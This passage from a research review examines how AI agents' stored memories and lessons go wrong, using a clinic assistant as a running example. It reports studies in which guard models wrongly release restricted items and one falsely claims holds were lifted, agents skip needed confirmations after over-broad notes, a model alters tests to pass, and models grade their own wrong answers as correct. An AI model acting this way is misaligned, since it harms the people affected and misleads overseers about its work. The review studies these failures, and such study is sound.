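Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87 percent of the effect in every model the researchers tested. It also worked better than repeating the rule where they compared the two.

To decide correctly, a guard has to notice that a file is marked as under a legal hold and then check whether anyone has lifted the hold on that particular file. The guards seem to have noticed the marking. In two Qwen models, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations could still tell the restricted item from an ordinary one after the look-alike. But it also scored the look-alike as restricted, so it was detecting the marking and not whether the hold was still in force. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most of the guards that went on to release the restricted item wrote that it was allowed. One guard wrote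 in its closing summary that the legal department had released the files with holds, which was true only of the look-alike.

A written status gives the guard the conclusion it had failed to infer. This is more useful for diagnosing the failure than for fixing it, because a system that already has every item's true status can block forbidden actions with ordinary code.

#### Training the guard on pairs

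The researchers' own remedy, *Paired Decision Distillation*, trains the guard on the distinction it misses. A teacher model that the look-alikes hardly affected, Qwen3.8-27B, worked through 384 queues that each contained a look-alike and a restricted item, with either one first. It also worked through 384 mirror queues, in which the restricted record appeared with its restriction lifted. The researchers then kept each guard's original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional weights to reproduce the teacher's replies at four points: the look-alike, the restricted item, one ordinary item and one move to the next item.

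The researchers trained eleven guards this way. On new queues of the same kinds, all eleven avoided a violation in at least 99.9 percent of runs after a look-alike. The guards also released the look-alikes at least as often as before, so they weren't simply refusing everything. The pairing was essential for one guard, granite-4.2-8B. When the released look-alikes were left out of its training, it avoided violations in only 42.1 percent of runs, compared with 81.8 percent before any training.

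The training carried over to two unfamiliar kinds of task in all but two of the guards. Instead of training the guards, developers can have the same model judge each release again in a fresh context, where it can't see its earlier decisions. This removed most of the effect overall, but it needs an extra model call for every release, and the guards asked the user more often.

#### From one session to a store

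The study took place within one session, with no store, and the decision the guard had just made was still in its context window. The queues were artificial, and in the main tests the models answered without reasoning first. The effect also appeared with reasoning turned on, in all four models that the researchers ran on a public phone-company customer service test. It didn't appear in any of seven models when the task was to send contracts for signature.

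In June, the clinic's assistant would instead see its March decision as a retrieved record. That might weaken the effect, since the model isn't continuing its own sequence of actions. But a system that retrieves by similarity would tend to select similar-looking cases, whereas the researchers had to add them to these queues deliberately. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome will vary by model, and that the largest models may not simply copy the old decision.

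### Resemblance and relevant likeness

Two records can be nearly identical but call for opposite answers. A file with an active hold and a file with a lifted hold may differ by a few words, so their embeddings will probably be close. The husband's message in June would likewise bring up the March record, because in both a family member asks for an appointment time. The mother's note and the matching phone number matter far more than that similarity, but they make up a small part of the text.

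Relevant precedents can also look different from the new case. Courts once grouped a coffee urn and a scaffold with a car because all three had hidden dangers. Suppose the clinic's assistant had refused to tell an employer when a patient would be at the clinic because the patient hadn't agreed to share that information. That refusal is probably a better guide to the husband's request than the March disclosure, since his wife hasn't given permission either. But a search for messages from relatives might never find it.

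Similarity is still useful for finding candidates, as in Chen and Zhang's first step. Whether a candidate is a precedent for the new case depends on whether the reason for the old decision is present again, and the assistant can check that only if it knows the facts of the new case independently of the old one. Before it retrieves any cases, the clinic's software could look up whether the husband is a listed contact and whether his wife has left any permission, and add both facts to his request. It could then search for cases that match on those facts as well as on wording. The clinic would still have to decide whether a note about transport counts as permission.

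## Turning single cases into general lessons

A stored episode helps an agent mainly when a similar case comes up again. A lesson can help with cases that look quite different from the one it came from, and it takes up less of the context window, which matters once a store holds hundreds of decisions. But a mistaken lesson can cause errors across that same wider range of cases. If the clinic's assistant had misjudged the March request, the episode might mislead it when another daughter asked about transport, while the lesson "if a family member asks for a patient's appointment time, give it" would mislead it whenever any relative asked for an appointment time.

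Whether consolidation is worth this risk depends on how well the model writes its lessons. The best-controlled evidence comes from puzzles and is discouraging. A study of privacy norms, whose design avoids many of the problems seen with the puzzles, had better results.

### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested consolidation under conditions that should have favoured it. Its main tasks were ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver sees pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. GPT-5.4 had already solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions to those puzzles and had it write lessons from them.

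After writing its lessons in one pass over the whole set, the model solved 18 of the 19 puzzles. When it instead went through the set repeatedly and updated its lessons after each puzzle, its score fell to 10 of 19 by the tenth round. The solutions were the same in both conditions, so the difference must have come from how the model updated its lessons.

The drop was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. Accuracy on the 19 puzzles then averaged 70.0 percent with one-pass lessons and 55.8 percent with streamed ones. Starting from puzzles that a model has already solved is a little flattering, because it would probably miss a few of them on a second attempt. A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer baseline:

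| GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles, ten runs | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

After one round, the average had barely changed, but the model failed the same 11 puzzles in every run. Without memory, it made different mistakes on different attempts. A bad lesson seems to have made it make the same mistake every time.

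To find out which part of the process caused the damage, the researchers restricted how the model could update its lessons. They gave it 400 solved examples, one at a time, and then tested it on 50 new puzzles of the same types. Without any memory, the model got 38.6 percent right.

| What the model does with each new example | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrites its existing lessons | 43.2% |
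| Adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the examples and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Deleting lessons helped, but editing them did harm. Showing the model its old lessons while it wrote new ones also did harm, presumably because it copied their errors. Hiding the old lessons isn't practical, though, because the model then keeps writing the same ones again. In a version with eight examples per update, the store grew to almost five times as many entries when the lessons were hidden as when they were visible, and it no longer fitted in the context window.

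The last row makes raw examples look slightly better than they are, because those examples were working programs. When the researchers stored them in ordinary language instead, accuracy was 70.4 percent, about the same as for the best set of lessons. So a lesson that is written once and not revised may lose little compared with the raw examples.

Stored cases did well on other tasks too. In a text-based simulation of household chores, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 51.6 percent of tasks without memory, 75.3 percent with the best of three lesson-writing methods and 91.1 percent with logs of earlier runs. Each log was a short summary of one run, so the advantage came more from keeping the cases separate than from keeping every detail. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 used simulated phone apps, one lesson-writing method reached 74 percent, compared with at most 70 percent for the logs.

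Models that managed their own memory declined too. Four of them had full control over what they stored and used as much reasoning as each allowed. GPT-5.5 rose from 78 percent without memory to a peak of 80 and then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 and then fell to 48, which was still a net gain, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ended ten points below where it started.

None of these tasks is moral. A puzzle has one right answer, so a bad lesson soon shows up as a failed puzzle. If the clinic's assistant applies a bad lesson about relatives, the caller may thank it and hang up without anyone noticing the mistake. On the other hand, a model has already learned a good deal about confidentiality in training and might ignore a lesson that conflicts with it, whereas it has little basis for ignoring an arbitrary rule about coloured grids.

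### How lessons go wrong

The study traces bad lessons to three causes, and each has a likely counterpart at the clinic.

Sometimes the model groups cases that don't belong together. In one run, after ten rounds on the 19 puzzles of six types, its memory held a single lesson: find the largest object, treat it as a frame, delete everything outside it and hollow out whatever is inside. The researchers then gave it a puzzle whose rule was to delete every object of one colour. It looked for a frame anyway and got all ten test grids wrong. Without memory, the same model got all ten right. An assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it grouped a daughter's request with an employer's because both people asked when someone would be at the clinic, even though the daughter wanted to arrange transport and the employer wanted to check on an absence.

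A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. This can happen in a single step, as when the March lesson lost the mother's note, or over many rewrites. In one series of rewrites, an early version gave an example of the measure to use when comparing objects, "e.g., max size". Fifty rounds later, the lesson referred only to a "derived per-object numeric attribute", omitting the measure the solver needed. In the household simulation, a small model rewrote the same memory 200 times. By the end, 21 of its 38 lessons began with an instruction to always light the target with a desk lamp. That instruction matters only for tasks that involve looking at something under a lamp, which made up 8 of the 48 test tasks.

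The third cause is a lack of variety in the examples. When the puzzles were all of one type, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations, because its lessons described the examples instead of the strategy behind them. If every relative who wrote to the clinic in spring happened to be a daughter arranging transport, the assistant might learn a lesson about daughters or transport instead of the patient's permission, which is what mattered.

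### A permission that outgrows its occasion

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied lost conditions in a user's permission to act without asking, which is much closer to a norm. An agent carried out one of twenty minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the job and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, with the note in view, it received a task where a mistake would be serious, such as a large payment run to an account nobody had verified.

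Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1 percent of these episodes when they had no note. With a note, Sonnet acted without the check in 66 to 81 percent of episodes and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding, but they affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks.

Liang and colleagues separate two points at which this can go wrong. Let sc(H) be the set of situations in which the original exchange H really justifies the behaviour, and sc(m) the set that the wording of the note m covers. The agent has overgeneralized in *writing* if

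$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset,$$

which means that the note covers situations the exchange does not. It overgeneralizes in *reading* if it acts on the note in a situation outside both sets. Of 599 notes, 93.0 percent rated as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on a five-level scale. One note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The user's words do suggest a lasting preference, so some generalization was reasonable. The notes left out that the user was talking about minor chores.

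To isolate overgeneralization that happens during reading, the researchers gave the agents the original transcript instead of a note. On tasks with a single item to act on, notes led to unsafe actions 4 to 20 times as often as transcripts. On tasks where the agent worked through a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83 percent of episodes whether it had the note or the transcript. Keeping the transcript therefore helps in some circumstances but doesn't guarantee safety, because the agent can infer an overly broad rule as it reads. Notes that looked broader also didn't reliably do more harm.

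The conversations were scripted, the high-stakes tasks were simulated, and the software showed the agent the note every time. With an ordinary memory store, an agent about to make a payment might not retrieve a note about deleting files.

### Writing the conditions down

Storing lessons in a format that requires their conditions can help keep those conditions from being lost. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives rules for programming agents from records of their earlier runs and stores each rule in five fields: when it applies, what not to do, any exceptions, what to do instead, and the relevant stage of the work. One rule applies when a test exposes a bug. The agent should repair the program and must not change the test to make the failure disappear, unless the task explicitly requires correcting the test.

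Liang and colleagues show why that exception needs its own field. They had agents repair tests that really were out of date, and the agents wrote themselves notes to update a test when it disagrees with the program. With such notes, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 74 percent of a set of programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, up from 29 percent without memory.

The clinic's lesson might look like this in the same format:

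When a relative asks for the time of a patient's appointment, the agent should not give it unless the caller's number matches a contact on the patient's file and the patient has left permission. Otherwise, the agent should offer to pass a message to the patient. It should apply this rule before replying.

*AgentGuard* merges two rules only if they concern the same decision under equivalent conditions and recommend the same response. It also links each rule to the runs it came from, so a reader could trace the clinic's rule back to the March episode and see that it rests on one case. But the format can't supply a condition that the model didn't identify, and an empty "unless" field looks the same whether the rule has no exceptions or nobody has thought of any.

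A cruder method is to apply each lesson only to the type of task it came from. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) does this and uses the agent's initial instructions for all other tasks. This avoided a mean loss of 0.112 from interference between task types at the first update, without reducing what the agent completed on the original type. However, it gives up most of the transfer that lessons are meant to provide. Someone also still has to decide what counts as one type of task, and "requests from relatives", for example, would be too broad for the March lesson.

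### Learning privacy norms from reported mistakes

Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, try to get the reach of lessons without all of the risk. Their system adapts a guardrail, a model that checks each action an agent proposes and either allows or refuses it. What a guardrail should allow often depends on local norms. Colleagues may share a client's details for routine coordination in one office and need specific authorization in another. The researchers leave the guardrail's weights fixed and let it learn from mistakes that users report, in a daily cycle:

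1. During the day, the guardrail decides each case. Its mistakes come back with the correct verdict.
2. Overnight, a stronger model turns the day's reports into at most three *broad policies*, such as one under which people in confidential roles may share information that is already public.
3. Ordinary software groups similar past cases. Wherever a group contains both verdicts, it writes narrow *local rules* that list how the allowed cases differ from the refused ones.
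4. The next day, the guardrail receives the policies and rules most similar to each new case. A broad policy reaches it only if enough evidence supports the policy.

Local rules are for places where one broad policy is bound to fail. If a group of similar cases makes up a share p of all requests, and the guardrail should refuse a fraction η of that group, then even the best single verdict for the whole group is wrong on a share

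$$p \cdot \min(\eta,\ 1-\eta)$$

of all requests. Suppose that a tenth of the clinic's messages come from relatives and that the assistant should refuse 70 percent of them. Refusing every relative would then be wrong for 3 percent of all messages. A narrower rule can recover some of that 3 percent, but it has nothing to add where every similar case has the same verdict.

#### The confidence gate

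The evidence test for broad policies estimates θ, the probability that a policy gives the right verdict in a new case. Before any reports, the system treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s supporting and c contradicting reports, its distribution for θ is Beta(1+s, 1+c). The confidence score is a low quantile of this distribution, a value that θ exceeds with high probability.

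With no contradictions, the probability that θ lies below x is x^(1+s), so the δ-quantile is

$$Q_\delta = \delta^{1/(1+s)}.$$

At the 10 percent quantile, a policy with one supporting report scores √0.1, or about 0.32, and one with nine scores 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.79. A simple success rate, s/(s+c), would not distinguish the two policies, because it would be 1 for both.

Kim and colleagues use the stricter 5 percent quantile and require a policy to score at least 0.55. Five supporting reports are enough to pass, with a score of 0.61, but four fall just short at 0.549. After one contradiction, a policy needs seven supporting reports. The test doesn't apply to local rules, because a rule about a disputed boundary will always have contradictions nearby. Local rules are passed to the guardrail along with their counts.

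#### Results with clean and wrong reports

The researchers simulated five to ten days of use on three benchmarks, two about sharing personal information and one about harmful requests to agents. They adapted two earlier systems for comparison: Synapse, which retrieves similar corrected cases but writes no lessons, and ReasoningBank, which writes broad policies but has no local rules or gate. They also reversed some of the reported verdicts at random to imitate unreliable users. The scores are macro-F1, the average of one score for refusals and one for approvals, with 1 for a perfect system. Each of the two is high when a system gives that verdict in most of the cases that call for it and in few others.

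| What the guardrail learns from | All reports correct | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Stored cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad policies (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

The middle two rows show the trade-off between cases and lessons. When the reports were correct, broad policies beat stored cases by 0.045. When a fifth of the reports were wrong, the policies lost 0.079 and the stored cases only 0.028, which left the two about level. A wrong case misleads the guardrail about similar cases, whereas a policy built on that case affects everything the policy covers.

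When the reports were correct, removing LiSA's local rules lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the gate lowered it only to 0.959. The gate mattered much more when 20 percent of the reports were reversed. LiSA then scored 0.917 with its gate, 0.883 with a gate based on the simple success rate, and 0.854 with no gate, which was slightly worse than storing cases. Local rules therefore made the boundaries more precise when the verdicts were reliable, but they could not make up for bad verdicts.

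The score also depended on which model wrote the policies. When the small model used as the guardrail also wrote them, the score with correct reports fell to 0.915, below ReasoningBank's score with the stronger model as writer. LiSA's prompt also includes similar past cases and their outcomes, so its results are evidence for combining cases with lessons, not for lessons alone.

#### What the counts and the simulation leave out

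The gate depends on accurate counts, and LiSA's initial counts are crude. When the model writes a policy from a day's reports, every report that day with the same verdict counts as support for it. A policy about lecture schedules can therefore begin with support from a report about medical records if the guardrail should have allowed both. The gate still improved the results, but a clinic would do better to count only reports about cases that the policy covers.

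The local rules are also crude because they mix relevant differences between cases with irrelevant ones. One pair of rules deals with whether to tell someone that a man named Ben attended a public lecture. The software recorded that the allowed cases mostly involved ordinary lectures and the refused ones fringe groups with radical beliefs, which might justify different verdicts. It also listed as decisive that Emily "expressed concern" in one case and Sarah "shared her growing fears" in another, which is unlikely to justify them. GenEth asked an ethicist which feature separated two conflicting cases, whereas LiSA lists whatever differs and leaves the guardrail to work out which differences justify different verdicts.

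The simulation was also easier than a real clinic, because every mistake led to a report, whoever it harmed. At the clinic, a husband whom the assistant wrongly refused would probably complain, but a patient whose appointment it wrongly disclosed might never find out. The reports would then favour disclosure, and so would the policies. Reversing verdicts at random doesn't reproduce this bias, because random errors partly cancel out. Nor does it reproduce the effect of one receptionist who misunderstands the rules and sends nine reports, which the gate would treat as nine independent pieces of evidence. Anyone who planted cases on purpose could exploit the same weakness. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong, and that their benchmarks are all in English.

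### Testing a lesson at its edges

LiSA's results suggest that privacy norms can generalize from a fairly small number of cases if people have given the verdicts and most similar cases have the same verdict. LiSA also never has a model rewrite an old policy, which was the practice that did the most damage on the puzzles. Instead, it keeps all the reports and rebuilds its policies from them every night. When two policies overlap, it keeps the wording of one and adds up their counts. The puzzle study and LiSA differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains LiSA's better results, but both suggest that it helps to avoid such rewriting.

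Counting reports is a slow way to discover that a policy is too broad, since somebody has to suffer the mistake first. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) test each lesson before storing it. The agent states the lesson as a hypothesis, with the condition under which it applies and the effect it should have. The system then temporarily applies the lesson to cases it should help with, similar-looking cases where it shouldn't apply, and tasks the agent can already do. It stores the lesson only if results improve on the first group and don't worsen beyond set limits on the other two. If the lesson helps but fails in an identifiable subset of cases, the agent gets one chance to narrow the condition.

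In a preliminary study, Tang and colleagues found that many lessons helped with cases like the original but did harm in cases that were slightly more different. Broad lessons did more of this harm than specific ones. Narrowing the condition for applying a lesson fixed many of the harmful ones without losing the benefit. With the full procedure, 3.6 percent of the lessons the agents stored were harmful. The tasks involved websites, apps and customer service tools.

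A lesson that does harm isn't necessarily wrong. It may be a sound lesson that the agent applied in the wrong situation, and then rewriting it would spoil it for the situations where it works. Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, try to tell these cases apart in teams of agents. They run each task again with only the lesson m in memory, and once more with no memory at all, and compare the scores:

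$$\Delta(q) = s(q;\ m) - s(q;\ \varnothing),$$

where s is the team's score on task q. If Δ is negative, a model checks whether the situation met the lesson's stated conditions. If it didn't, the system leaves the wording alone and may add a condition for when to avoid the lesson. If it did, and the model can point to a specific defect, the system edits the lesson and tests the new version on earlier tasks before storing it. On one set of planning tasks, the full method scored 29.15 out of 100. Without the information about when and by whom each lesson should be used, it scored 27.40, and without the tests of edited lessons, 26.31. These are modest differences from a small model, though they pointed the same way on programming tasks.

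Hao and colleagues note that their method requires tasks that a computer can repeat and score automatically, and Tang and colleagues' procedure has the same requirement. Nobody can rerun the March disclosure to see whether the mother minds, and no program can score the answer. At the clinic, a person would have to judge the test cases. The manager could judge variants of the March request, generated as in *Case Repositories*. The lesson about family members would fail on every variant in which the manager thought the assistant should refuse.

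She would also need to include cases where the assistant should disclose. Hao and colleagues' system never removes a condition for not applying a lesson, even if later cases show that the condition is too broad. If the assistant concluded from June that the lesson doesn't apply to husbands, it would keep refusing husbands whose wives had asked the clinic to keep them informed. A test set with only requests that the assistant should refuse would not reveal this mistake.

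## Lessons drawn from lucky and unlucky outcomes

Systems that automatically score lessons treat a decision as worth repeating if it turned out well. The clinic's assistant could easily do the same, because its record of the March request ends with "The mother attended." But the mother might have attended anyway, and her attendance doesn't show whether she minded her daughter knowing the time. A well-judged disclosure could also end badly if, for instance, the daughter mentioned the time to a relative her mother was avoiding, which nobody at the clinic could have foreseen.

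### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked students to rate other people's decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. This is *outcome bias*, which means letting the result affect one's view of a decision when it has no bearing on how good the decision was.

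Only 20 students took part in Baron and Hershey's study, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) found the same effect with 692 people. Lewis and Simmons (2020) report that it also appears in judgements about ethics. Disapproving of the bias doesn't seem to prevent it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no had still rated the successful decisions higher.

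Outcomes can be good evidence, though. If an observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is some sign that the decision-maker ignored a risk. An outcome can also help someone estimate the odds in later cases. Suppose a player wins by drawing a red card. With an ordinary deck, half the cards are red, and drawing one and putting it back teaches the player nothing. With a deck of unknown composition, a red card suggests that the deck contains many of them. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, then after r red and k black draws the chance of red on the next draw is

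$$\frac{r+1}{r+k+2},$$

so one red card raises it from 1/2 to 2/3.

Baron and Hershey used such decks to show that people can get this backwards. An imaginary student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one, which made sense only after a loss. Yet when the student won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the student lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

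Researchers have disputed how often judging by outcomes is a mistake. Hershey and Baron later criticised other studies for failing to establish that it was a bias, and Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that researchers can study the habit without settling whether it is a bias. The clinic doesn't know how often listed contacts misuse appointment times, so a complaint about a listed contact is worth recording. But the complaint is poor evidence that the assistant decided badly on the facts it had.

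### Moral luck

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether luck can affect how much blame a person deserves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, it seems right that people are morally assessable only for what depends on factors under their control (the Control Principle), but most people's judgements conflict with this. Suppose two conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked and the brakes on both cars fail, but only one car has a child in its path. Most people would blame that car's driver more. If they are right, there is *moral luck*. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made such cases famous in the 1970s. Adam Smith held that praise and blame belong ultimately to a person's intentions, which would make the two drivers equally blameworthy. Nagel doubted that the problem has a solution, because luck also affects people's circumstances,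 characters and intentions.

An agent doesn't have to settle how much blame each driver deserves to store the lesson that both should learn, which is to have their brakes checked. The driver who got home safely has just as much reason to learn it but is less likely to. The accident may also teach both drivers something about how often neglected brakes fail, if they had no idea.

Williams gave a harder example, a painter modelled on Gauguin who leaves his family to pursue his art. Williams thought only success could justify this choice. If so, nothing the painter knew beforehand could show that it was right. The justification for a decision about appointment times rarely depends on the outcome in this way.

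### A chance failure in the log

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether lessons carry luck into a model's next decision. The study uses 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two interchangeable tools that cost the same. A log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs shows that the better tool succeeds 80 to 93 percent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 percent. The gap is wide enough that one more result can't reverse it. Each test has four steps:

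1. A scripted agent uses one of the tools. Nakayashiki assigns the result, either a success or a passing error such as a temporarily unavailable server.
2. A model reads about this run and writes a lesson. It follows the instructions of ReasoningBank, which have one version for successes and another for failures.
3. A new session of the same model receives the full log, the previous run's result and one memory item. The item may be this lesson, a lesson from the opposite result or an irrelevant fact.
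4. The model names the tool it would use first in the next run.

Nakayashiki published the protocol before the main test, in which eleven models gave 90,084 answers. After the better tool had failed by chance, they chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of runs with the lesson from that failure in memory. They did so in only 0.4 percent with an irrelevant fact, and in 0.4 percent with a lesson from a success. To allow for the effect of the failure itself, Nakayashiki also subtracted the rates after a success:

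$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The first bracket is the difference between failure and success when the model has the matching lesson, and the second is the same difference when it has the irrelevant fact. The lesson gave the model no new evidence about the tools, yet it changed the model's choice.

The lesson had this effect only when it accompanied the reported failure. When the same lesson followed a success, models chose the worse tool 0.2 percent of the time. In one example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other *in the same run*. In the next session, the model applied this advice to a new run and started with the worse tool. It used the lesson outside its stated conditions, as happened with the permissions that Liang and colleagues studied. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, described one failure as "expected variance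 (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool.

In half the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the rest. Switching tools is a clear mistake only when failures are known to be independent. Without the note, a model might reasonably suspect that the better tool was still broken, so the 11.6 percent isn't purely an error rate.

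#### Differences between models and two rewritten instructions

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One added a three-sentence note telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The other used a single instruction for both successes and failures and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table gives the percentage of runs in which models chose the worse tool after a chance failure.

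| Model | Original instructions | Added note | Single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Average of all eleven | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

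Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, whichever of these lessons they read. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 5.1 percent of runs with the original instructions, and GPT-6 Luna in 3.1 percent. Each model read its own lessons, so the study can't show whether the first three models wrote better lessons or read them more carefully.

Both changes helped on average, but neither helped Mistral Large 4. Every failure in the study was bad luck, so a model that never learned from failures would have done very well. Nobody has tested whether these instructions would also stop a model from detecting that a tool had really broken.

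Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost never followed a planted instruction in memory to use the worse tool when it came without a reason. But lessons they had written themselves still misled them, so a developer who tested only with planted instructions of this kind would have missed the problem.

#### Lucky successes

When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, models chose it again in 0.4 percent of runs when given the resulting lesson and in 0.3 percent when given an irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki concludes only that the lesson's effect was below 10 points, although the estimate was close to zero. One possible reason for the contrast with unlucky failures is that under ReasoningBank's failure instructions, the model has to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes a fault. After a lucky success, the log contained evidence against the worse tool.

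The clinic has no log of how often patients are content with a disclosure, so a lucky disclosure might have more influence there than a lucky tool did in the study. The study is also about tools, not about what is permitted. Each model read one lesson once, so the study doesn't show what happens when an agent has to retrieve the lesson from a large store or when similar lessons accumulate.

### Scores that agents give themselves

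An agent often doesn't find out how its task turned out, so a model has to guess. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 percent of its wrong answers as correct; the figure was 41 percent for GPT-5.4 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers didn't check all the models' answers in the same way, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

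A high score makes an agent trust a record. If the agent then copies a wrong answer, it may approve the copy as well. Asadolahi and colleagues describe this loop with p, the share of trusted records that are wrong. The agent's error rate is e = e₀ + κp, where e₀ is its error rate without bad records and κ is how strongly bad records raise it. If it approves a share ℓ of its wrong answers and a share s of its right ones, the store settles where

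$$p = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}.$$

For an agent that writes database queries, the researchers measured e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. With these values, the equation gives a share of wrong records of p = 0.45, and the actual share was 0.42. If bad records had no influence on later answers (κ = 0), the equation would give only 0.28. All the measurements come from one agent, so they support the account of the loop but can't be used to predict how bad it would be in other agents.

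Memory still raised this agent's accuracy slightly, from 52.4 percent to 54.0. Accuracy rose to 56.9 percent when ordinary software lowered the scores of suspicious records, such as queries that crashed, returned nothing or searched for a name that wasn't in the question.

Regrading the records with another model helped much less than checking them against outside evidence. In the store of factual answers, the correlation between score and correctness rose from 0.22 to 0.32 when GPT-5.4 regraded the answers, and to 0.81 when a checker consulted retrieved evidence. GPT-5.4 tended to overrate the same answers as the original model. At the clinic, checking the patient's file would be a more independent test than asking a second model whether the assistant's account sounded reasonable.

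### Wrong explanations of real failures

An agent can know that it failed and still learn the wrong lesson. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines logs of Reflexion, a method in which an agent explains each failed attempt in writing and reads its explanations before trying again. The agent, GPT-3.5-turbo, did simulated household chores and was told only whether it had succeeded. It wrote explanations on 50 tasks. On 16 of them, at least half of the explanations after the first were near copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 explanations for these 16 tasks named the right object. One of the tasks was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine. All 14 explanations for it were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the agent was given the correct task again at the start of each attempt.

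The explanations clearly did harm in two of the 16 tasks. The agent solved both at the first attempt without memory, but needed seven and eight attempts with it. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts even without memory, so they may have been too hard.

GPT-3.5-turbo is very old, and the somewhat newer GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time. The more lasting problem is that a bare report of failure doesn't identify the cause. When Dixit and colleagues had software list the specific actions that had failed, 86 percent of GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations named the right object, but the model still solved only three of the 16 tasks. If a patient told the clinic only that she was unhappy with a message, the assistant might conclude that it should have withheld the time, when she disliked the tone.

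### What to write down before the outcome

After a bad result, Baron and Hershey recommend reanalysing the decision from the decision-maker's point of view. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019) gives similar advice on case reviews. It also suggests checking that staff aren't making a choice only because it once worked in a different situation. A reviewer needs a record of what the decision-maker knew to do either.

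The assistant should write this part of the record before it learns the outcome. People who know how something ended tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found that hindsight bias affects people's evaluations of decisions independently of outcome bias. The bias may be stronger in language models. Nakayashiki cites a replication of a study on legal responsibility in which models showed much larger hindsight effects than people did.

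A better record of the March request might read:

> *4 March, before replying.* A woman asks for the time of her mother's appointment. Her number matches the contact on file, and the file includes a note from the mother that her daughter arranges transport. I don't know whether the mother has changed her mind since. I will give the time but not the doctor or the reason for the visit, because she needs only the time to arrange transport. *11 March.* The mother attended. Nobody has asked her about the disclosure, and no manager has reviewed it.

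A manager can judge the first entry without seeing the second. The outcome is still worth keeping because several similar outcomes may show how far the clinic can rely on listed contacts. LiSA's gate similarly requires several reports before accepting a policy.

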